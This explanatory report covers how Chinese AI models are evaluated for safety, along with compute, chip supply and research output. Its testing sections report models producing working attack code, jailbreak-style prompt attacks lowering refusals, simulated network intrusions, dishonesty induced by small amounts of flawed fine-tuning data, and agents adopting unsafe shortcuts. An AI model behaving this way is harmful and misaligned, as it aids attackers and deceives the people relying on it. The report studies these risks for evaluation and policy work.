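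For the hacking tests, the laboratory used PACEbench, a benchmark in which models carry out complete attacks on simulated systems, and extended it to 32 environments. According to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, seven models had taken an earlier version. Some could exploit a single flaw, but they did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. In separate hacking challenges for the update, models solved many easy and medium tasks but failed those that required long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

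These findings are already outdated, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has successfully attacked a defended network in UK AISI's simulations. UK AISI used different tests, so its result doesn't show which zone K3.1 Pro belongs in, but the green label of July 2025 is weak evidence about the models that people can download now.

Liu and colleagues added an experiment on how further training affects deception. They found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its new training examples were flawed. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, because a company that adapts one to its own data could accidentally make it less honest.

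In another new set of tests, the laboratory followed agents over time. Agents that build up memories and make their own tools can pick up unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The laboratory also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and using it did not seem to make them less safe.

The update also pays more attention to remedies. One training method reduced how much models gave in to manipulation by 62% in the best case. The July report's abstract and introduction assigned models to zones, but the update's do not do this for the new models, which makes it harder to see whether any model had crossed a line since July.

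### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

CAICT belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 open models that write code. ChinAI reports that nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

CAICT published the full results that November, and *AI Safety in China* summarises the combined figures. People without expertise obtained working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts. When testers used advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time.

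A state institute published these unflattering results for three of the country's best-known developers. CAICT has evidently not used anonymity to hide the problem altogether. The table shows what CAICT withheld, compared with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAICT's coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names and versions | Number of models from each developer |
| Results | Scores by named model for general capability, zones for risk areas | Number of models in each risk class, combined rates, details of two unnamed high-risk models |
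| Test questions | Many come from public benchmarks | Size and make-up of the set |
| Methods | Named software and settings for the capability tests | Number of attack methods |
| Thresholds | An explanation of how it derives the lines | Names of the four classes |

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, gives more detail on the test set. The set has more than 15,000 items covering nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods. CAICT made them from pieces of real open-source projects. The report doesn't reproduce the items, list the 13 methods or give the cut-offs between risk classes.

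Keeping test questions private is normal. CAISI does so with PortBench, but it reports which model got which score. CAICT withholds both, and outsiders learn less because of the missing model names than they would if only the questions were private.

### What the numbers reveal without names

A foreign reader can still infer that weak safeguards were common among Chinese open coding models in mid-2025 and not limited to one company, because 11 of the 15 models tested were medium or high risk. At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been in that group, since only four models were below medium risk.

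The same reasoning gives no firm result for either of the other two companies alone. DeepSeek's two models could both have been among the best four, or the best four could all have been Zhipu's. At least two of the companies' six models were medium or high risk, but the reader can't tell whose.

A company choosing a model learns even less. There are 300,300 ways to assign 15 models to classes of one, three, nine and two. Without other information, each model has a 2 in 15 (about 13%) chance of being one of the two high-risk models.

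Combined rates have a similar weakness. If eight models always resisted malicious rewriting and seven never did, the average would be 53.3%, almost exactly CAICT's figure. It would be about the same if every model resisted roughly half the time. A buyer could avoid the problem by choosing the right model in the first case but not the second.

Without the full method, a reader may also misunderstand what a rate measures. *AI Safety in China* says that 9.5% of outputs needed no modification to cause real harm. If this means 9.5% of all attempts, nearly a third of the working attack code was ready to use, but if it means 9.5% of the working code, only about 3% of all attempts produced code that was ready to use.

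An outsider could download the Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek coding models of that period and test them with other questions. That would produce useful evidence about the models, but it couldn't confirm or refute CAICT's ratings. If the outsider found five high-risk models instead of two, the difference could come from the questions, the model versions, the rating cut-offs or a mistake by either tester.

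### Why CAICT might leave out the names

CAICT doesn't explain in its 2026 report why it keeps the results anonymous, but it's probably partly because it needs companies to take part. It runs its broader safety benchmark with more than 30 organisations through an industry alliance, and it invites companies to register their products. Companies that expect public embarrassment may stay away, and CAICT would then learn nothing about products it can't download. This explains the coding test less well, because all 15 models were open and CAICT didn't need permission to test them. It may still have wanted to stay on good terms with developers whose cooperation it would need later.

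CAICT may also want to protect Chinese companies. Its parent ministry is responsible for developing the industry and overseeing parts of it, and foreign governments could use a list of high-risk Chinese models to argue for restrictions. The 2026 report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their guidance and support. One of them made most of the models in the coding test, though the thanks are not evidence that they influenced any rating.

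The strongest public-interest argument for anonymity is that naming the model that most readily writes attack code would save criminals some work. The benefit of anonymity is probably small, since a criminal can try 15 free models in an afternoon, while many businesses that use them will never run such a test. Software researchers often handle this conflict by telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details later. CAICT already runs a database where researchers can report AI vulnerabilities, so it could name the models once their developers had released better versions. The old weights would remain in circulation, but users would know to replace them.

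Anonymity removes much of the pressure on developers. If Remler is right about why Tencent's and ByteDance's refusal rates recovered, naming the two high-risk models might have had a similar effect.

### CAICT's other tests and the 2026 round

CAICT sometimes names the model it tested. It worked with the financial technology company Ant Group to test DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new kind of content security risk, because a model may write something in its reasoning that it would leave out of the final answer.

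CAICT also reports that the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. This finding is harder to use because CAICT does not name the model or give the starting rate. A 200% rise could mean from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

CAICT also measures hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. In one test, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%, and the rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT's own report also gives a rate above 30% for models that handle images as well as text, again without naming them.

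These tests have little to do with catastrophic risk, though CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. An update in early 2025 reported only on hallucination. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded that CAICT was narrowing the scope of its testing, then corrected himself after finding the coding tests. Even a specialist who reads Chinese can wrongly infer from a gap in CAICT's publications that it isn't running a test.

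Version 2.0 of the benchmark has five parts, one of which covers frontier risks. In its November 2025 report, however, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely to occur soon. *AI Safety in China* called it surprising that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAICT itself observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intent. A foreign government would therefore still need Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for most catastrophic risks, even if CAICT stopped anonymizing its results.

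CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests planned for June and July 2026. ChinAI lists coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and automated security tools among the subjects. One test measures how much coding an AI system does on its own, which could interest people who study loss of control. CAICT said it would issue certificates and publish results. The certificates may further skew what the public learns, because companies can show customers a certificate for a good result and keep quiet about a bad one.

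Because companies choose whether to register, the new results will also be hard to compare with those of 2025. A smaller share of high-risk models could mean that safeguards had improved or that developers with weak models had stayed away. Readers would need the names of the participants in both years to distinguish these explanations.

The authorities have since begun building another state-led safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026). The benchmark addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are closer to CAICT's priorities than to Shanghai AI Laboratory's.

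### China's counterpart to the foreign institutes

For foreign officials who want to discuss such tests, the nearest Chinese equivalent of UK AISI or CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), it appeared in February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris and after other countries' safety institutes had formed a network without China.

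CnAISDA is an association of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test models itself. They reported that several members did run tests, though of sometimes unclear quality, and found the association's exact relationship with the government hard to establish. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also called it an "engagement platform", and argued that a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence that China's leaders were worried about frontier AI.

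By July 2026 evaluation had become a more prominent part of CnAISDA's work, but mainly as a subject of discussion. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a closed-door meeting on frontier AI evaluation and standards that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad. The testing work presented there came from members such as Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA promised to advance research on evaluation, promote standards and continue "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes. The account mentions no model that CnAISDA had tested in its own name.

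Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the meeting that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust in AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports come fairly close to meeting those criteria, but CAICT's coding results do not, even though CAICT helped found the association.

### What the regulator's reviews make public

The CAC has legal powers that neither tester has. Companies must complete a security assessment and a filing before they launch a generative AI service to the public. But the CAC's public register contains no scores for hacking, weapons or loss of control. The rules also put political content first, so clearance is weak evidence about any of these dangers.

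The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, where in November 2025 an expert committee warned in a report of AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and threats to human survival, and proposed shared testing tools and an early-warning system. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report. Their warnings may influence the CAC, but they are not findings from its reviews. If the CAC does ask a developer whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, foreign testers cannot see the answer.

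## Estimating computing power: DeepSeek's declared training cost and China's chip supply

Foreign testers usually have to wait for a model's release, but computing power can give an earlier signal. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which leave traces in trade records, company accounts and satellite images. Analysts estimate how much computation training a model took, and count the chips a company or country could use.

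### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek published unusually full figures for training its V3 model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it declared 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips at once, so training would have taken about eight weeks.

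The figure attracted wide attention and some disbelief, because V3 seemed nearly as good as the best American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s to train, about 11 times as many as V3.

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. Since the figure is a rental price for chip time, it doesn't cover wages either. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training does not appear in the cost table.

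Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a frontier model. If that was true of V3, the whole programme used chip time worth at least $28 million.

### Checking the declared hours

An outsider can compare the declared hours with the size of the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, and the usual approximation is

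training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token and each active parameter, the chips perform about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula counts only active parameters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

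6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10^24.

The formula also accounts for most of the difference from Llama, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text. Llama needed about 11 times as many hours as V3, which is what the formula predicts if both companies used their chips equally well.

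An H800 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns from the 14.8 trillion tokens. In that time the chips could have performed at most 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The training compute estimated above is 17% of that maximum, or about 34% of the lower maximum for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of number formats, so the real utilisation is between the two. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation for a well-tuned run on its own chips, so DeepSeek's reported hours are plausible.

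This check would expose a large understatement, because the training would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours even if the chips had been used perfectly. It could miss a smaller understatement. If DeepSeek had used twice the hours it declared, its chips would have run at 9% to 17% of their maximum, which would be poor but possible.

The check also relies on DeepSeek's own token count. Anyone can count V3's parameters by downloading it, but the weights don't show how much text it was trained on. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compares the declared count with a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens. Its formulas predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's numbers. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, mostly because it uses a lower price for computing.

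### What developers disclosed about later models

Epoch AI labels each of its compute estimates with a confidence level, which depends on how much the developer has disclosed. For models from 2025, it is "confident" in its estimates for DeepSeek's R1 (4.0 × 10^24 FLOP) and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 (4.4 × 10^24 FLOP). It labels its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10^24 FLOP) "likely". Its estimate for Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25 FLOP), which Alibaba offered only through its API, is "speculative". Epoch gives no estimate for Qwen Plus, another API model, and labels it "unknown".

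The method works better on Chinese developers than on American ones because American developers disclose less. Epoch marks the compute of most of the recent Claude and Gemini models as unknown, and its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

For 2026 models an outsider can still use the formula, but with less to check it against.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | What the developer disclosed |
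|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Tokens, chip type, number of chips and hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Tokens |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0 (2026) | 48 billion on average | Over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Tokens and number of chips |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10^25 | Parameters |

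The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model's parameter and token counts, but its introduction has no table of chip hours and costs like the one in V3's report. If DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro on H800s as efficiently as V3, the run would have taken about 7.9 million chip hours and cost nearly $16 million at the old rental price. The real figure could be quite different, since the chips and software have changed. The estimate also leaves out V4's later training, in which DeepSeek built separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in one model.

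The estimate for Kimi K3 is much weaker because Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens. Cunningham borrowed the figure of 35 trillion from LongCat, a model from the delivery company Meituan, and arrived at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The simple formula gives 2.2 × 10^25. The result would be 1.2 × 10^25 if Moonshot used 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 if it used 50 trillion.

Meituan said that it had trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name them, but said that each had less memory than an H800. Huawei's newer chips all have more, so Cunningham inferred that Meituan had used the older Ascend 910B or something similar. At 30% utilisation, and with an allowance for failures, the run would have taken 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on the whole cluster, which makes the claim feasible. Meituan published neither the duration nor the utilisation, so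 outsiders cannot tell how efficient the run was.

Some disclosures look more informative than they are. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 258,048 chip hours for one stage of training MiniMax-M1 in 2025. That is exactly 512 chips running for three weeks, so the precise-looking figure adds no further information. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the guide lists 2,016 H800 chips but neither training tokens nor hours, and an outsider needs one of those to estimate the compute.

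### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

It is hard to estimate a developer's total stock of chips from a single model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but it could have had many more.

A second figure leaked in July 2026, when a transcript of a private question-and-answer session between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips.

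Cunningham considers this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, where memory speed often matters most, but estimates that for training, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten Huawei chips. At that ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

The leaked figure's biggest omission is DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, which the company still seems to reserve for its most important training runs. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of V4's training. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly run DeepSeek's models for customers and do much of the later training, but that there is no evidence that they were used for pre-training. Therefore, neither 2,048 nor 16,000 is an estimate of DeepSeek's total computing power, and the two figures do not contradict each other.

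### China's total stock

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's maximum 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the chips from every source and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
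| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but two estimates this uncertain could agree by luck. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

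Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives just over 5% for the end of 2025. That figure includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers own, and it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives about 10% since 2022, based on customs records and China's own production.

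ChinaTalk's numbers are consistent with both. Epoch put the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents. By ChinaTalk's count, legal imports and Huawei chips come to about 6% of that, all the chips inside China come to 9%, and adding rented chips brings the share to 14%.

#### Legal purchases

The chips Nvidia and AMD sold to China are the easiest to count, because both companies publish accounts and made special models for that market. The main uncertainty is how many of Nvidia's A100s went to China before the first US export controls of October 2022, because Nvidia was then selling the same chip worldwide.

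The conversion to H100-equivalents matters more than the number of chips. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, but these amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. It has fast memory, though, and ChinaTalk notes that it may be better than an H100 for running models.

Legal sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China nearly stopped in 2026. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). US regulators required Chinese buyers to use Nvidia's H200 only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad.

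A change in these rules would quickly make the estimates obsolete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million H200s to China in a year. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those sales alone would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire stock.

#### Smuggled chips

CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to extend the estimate to the end of 2025.

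The first method starts with chips that disappeared on the way to their official buyers. Indictments and news reports describe cases totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave an estimate of about 530,000.

In the second method, Epoch estimated black-market sales in China by multiplying the estimated number of sellers in 2025 (20 to 200) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added chips that buyers imported without a dealer, for a total of about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

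That range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed 10% to 80%. For example, if 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but 2 million at 10%.

A few large cases also dominate the evidence. Employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the chips on Epoch's list. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

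Trade statistics offer a separate check. In September 2026 Epoch reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it can't simply be added to the other estimates because it may include the same chips. Megaspeed's missing chips, for example, were supposed to be in Malaysian data centres.

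#### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing power is the largest item in ChinaTalk's total and the hardest to check. Chinese companies could generally use advanced chips in foreign data centres legally, so there were few court cases to learn from. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, especially a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, and multiplied the result by a largely guessed factor to allow for unknown ones. All four big American cloud providers declined to say what share of their computing power served Chinese companies.

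ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese developers probably can't use these chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. A reader objected that distance from the data centre is no barrier to training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right, since the chips in a training run mostly communicate with one another inside the data centre. Moonshot has warned that losing its overseas computing power could double the time between its major releases, which suggests that such chips matter for development.

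The US licensing rule of 19 November 2026 may have reduced this supply, but ChinaTalk's estimate predates it.

#### Huawei's production

Huawei makes most of the AI chips produced in China. It does not publish full production figures, so analysts estimate them. They start with the number of silicon wafers that factories can process, estimate the yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work), and check whether there is enough memory to complete the chips.

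Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that foundries including SMIC and Hua Hong aimed to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Export controls keep these foundries from getting the best manufacturing machines, so they have to print fine patterns in several passes, which lowers the yield. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the processors in its newest chip smaller to improve the yield, since a large processor is more likely to contain a defect.

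Epoch regards high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor, as the tightest limit. For 2026 it estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips:

- 750,000 with a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity
- 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
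- 80,000 with newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory

Together these equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips.

David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. If one B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, that is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's figure.

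The weakest part of Epoch's calculation is its estimate of how much foreign memory Huawei still has and how much more it can smuggle, since a third of the chips depend on that memory. Epoch thinks that without it, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Counting Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents probably also overstates how useful they are for training, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on the chips, even though Huawei sent its own engineers.

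Other Chinese companies add to this supply. Cunningham estimates that one of them, Cambricon, shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025, and Chan says it planned to deliver 500,000 in 2026.

### Official totals and satellite images

An official speech in March 2026 put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10^21 operations a second) at the end of 2025, according to the same reader of the ChinaTalk article. The reader did not give the number format. The capacity would equal about 800,000 H100s if the figure means 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it means 16-bit operations. If it means 32-bit operations, which an H100 performs far more slowly, it would equal about 24 million, more than Epoch's total for the whole world.

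The 16-bit reading fits best, because it comes close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports a national target for 2025 of 300,000 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. The official total is five times as large, but it is probably in a different format, so China did not necessarily exceed its target fivefold.

Satellite images can show individual data centres without help from the authorities. Epoch AI has used them to follow a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia since land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes how analysts look for signs that a building is in use, such as spinning fans and water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 they saw a crane and no vapour over one building, so they did not count it. In May they saw moving fans and parked cars and added it to the total.

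The analysts use the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the chips can use, and they use company statements and the efficiency of available chips to estimate the computing power. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Because the images do not show what is inside the buildings, Epoch assumes two types of Huawei chip and multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. If every rack were in use, the estimate would rise to about 107,000. Ownership can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another site in Inner Mongolia but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

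Adding up such sites would also miss smaller or unidentified ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using satellite images to help monitor future international AI agreements. These images would be better suited to monitoring limits on very large data centres than limits on what companies do inside them.

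### Does more computing power mean more danger?

Training compute is a poor guide to how capable a model is, let alone how dangerous. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, although Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took six times as much compute. Kimi K2 Thinking scored within three points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute, if Epoch's speculative figure for Grok is right. Better methods explain part of these differences, and distillation from stronger models may explain some of the rest. For the same reasons, Kimi K3 could approach the frontier with only about a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in a 2023 US order.

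The usual formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a growing part of training in which a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well. DeepSeek declared only 5,000 chip hours for all of V3's training that followed pre-training and the extension to longer texts. MiniMax used about 50 times as many on reinforcement learning for M1.

Such later training can outweigh a large difference in pre-training. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, used about a quarter as much pre-training compute as V4 Pro. In July 2026 DeepSeek trained it further without changing its size, and said the model now beat the preview version of V4 Pro on several coding and agent tests.

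Running a model also takes computing power, and a developer can use more of it to let the model reason for longer or to run more copies. The number of chips alone doesn't determine how long a model can reason or how many copies can run, because models become more efficient. On texts of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed.

Computing power is still worth watching, partly because it gives earlier warning than any test. In August 2026 Epoch could see the shell of a building at Horinger, which Epoch expects to open in February 2028 with Huawei's newer chips. Chip counts also reflect what companies could do with unreleased models. The companies themselves treat chips as a limit. Liang has said that money was never DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

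The number of chips also affects how much a dangerous model could do at once. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips running V4 Pro could process at least 3.1 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 31,000 of UK AISI's simulated network attacks at 100 million tokens each. The number of chips matters most for dangers that need many copies of a model, such as a state's hacking campaign or automated AI research, and much less for a single criminal, who could do serious damage with a few rented chips.

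Chip estimates also help answer tilmanr and Schaeffer's question of how much of China's progress depends on foreign sources. Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of ChinaTalk's total, compared with 32% for domestic chips. Stricter enforcement could therefore remove a large part of China's computing power.

Losing foreign chips probably would not prevent China from training another model like K3. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for much of a year, could support a development programme on that scale. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the version with high-bandwidth memory in 2026. If both estimates are right, the loss would mainly limit how many such programmes Chinese companies could run at once and how quickly they could finish them.

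## Counting papers and patents: what research output shows about capability and safety

Papers and patents are evidence of which methods Chinese developers are working on and whether anyone is working on safety, whereas estimates of computing power show only what those developers could train. Publication and patent records are also public, go back many years and allow comparisons between countries. China leads the world in AI by most counts of papers and patents, although its best models trail the best American ones.

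### How a count is made

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. A program checks each title and abstract against a list of 15,000 computer science topics, first for exact matches and then for related wording. Each paper counts once for every country where one of its authors works, so a paper with two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university adds one to each country's count.

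Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory assigns papers to countries in the same way in its *Country AI Activity Metrics* dataset, using its own collection of more than 260 million articles. The authors' nationality doesn't matter, so a paper written by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts for the United States.

Both counts probably understate China's output. Stanford HAI covers only English-language publications, and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns in the documentation for its *Country Activity Tracker* that the tracker's sources miss many papers in Chinese. Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of the AI papers from 2024, a sudden increase that it attributes to changes in the catalogue's data. Missing addresses may explain part of that year's fall of three percentage points in the American share.

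Counting patents takes an extra step because one invention can lead to applications in several countries. The Observatory groups these documents into a patent family, counts the family once and assigns it to the country where the inventor first applied. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2026), a US government report, instead assigns patents to countries by where the inventors live.

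Deciding which patents concern AI can change the result more than any of these rules. Fang, Gu and colleagues, in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a new classifier because the US patent office's own one performed badly. If 1,000 patents concerned AI, the office's classifier would find 375 of them and wrongly add about 550 others. The new one would find 913 and wrongly add about 28. The totals, about 925 and 941, would both be close to the true 1,000, even though most of the patents in the first would not concern AI. These error rates come from American patents. For Chinese patents, the researchers checked only whether the citations and vocabulary resembled those of known AI patents.

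With this classifier, Fang and colleagues counted 183,302 Chinese AI patents granted in 2023. Stanford HAI's figures imply only about 121,000 worldwide that year, so totals from different counts aren't comparable.

### The latest figures

The most recent figures on patent filings come from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and cover only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They appear in the National Law Review's *WIPO Data Shows China’s Generative AI Patent Surge Outpacing the World* (2026).

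| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | Stanford HAI |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | Stanford HAI |
| Generative AI patent families published | Over 43,000 in 2024 and 2025 together | About 4,380 in 2025 | National Law Review |
| AI patents granted, 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | Fang and colleagues |
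| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | Stanford HAI |

The United States had a much larger lead in the 100 most cited papers of 2021, with 64 to China's 33. Whether it still leads in influential research depends on the cut-off. In *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, Poleg used the top 10% of papers instead of the top 100 and found China ahead. He compared each paper only with others from the same field and year, because older papers have had more time to collect citations, and he left out papers published after 2022 for the same reason. China may well produce more very good papers while the United States still produces slightly more of the most cited ones.

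### How the patent ranking reverses

China received six times as many AI patents as the United States in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But later patents cite American AI patents more often, with 52% of citations going to US patents and 30% to Chinese ones.

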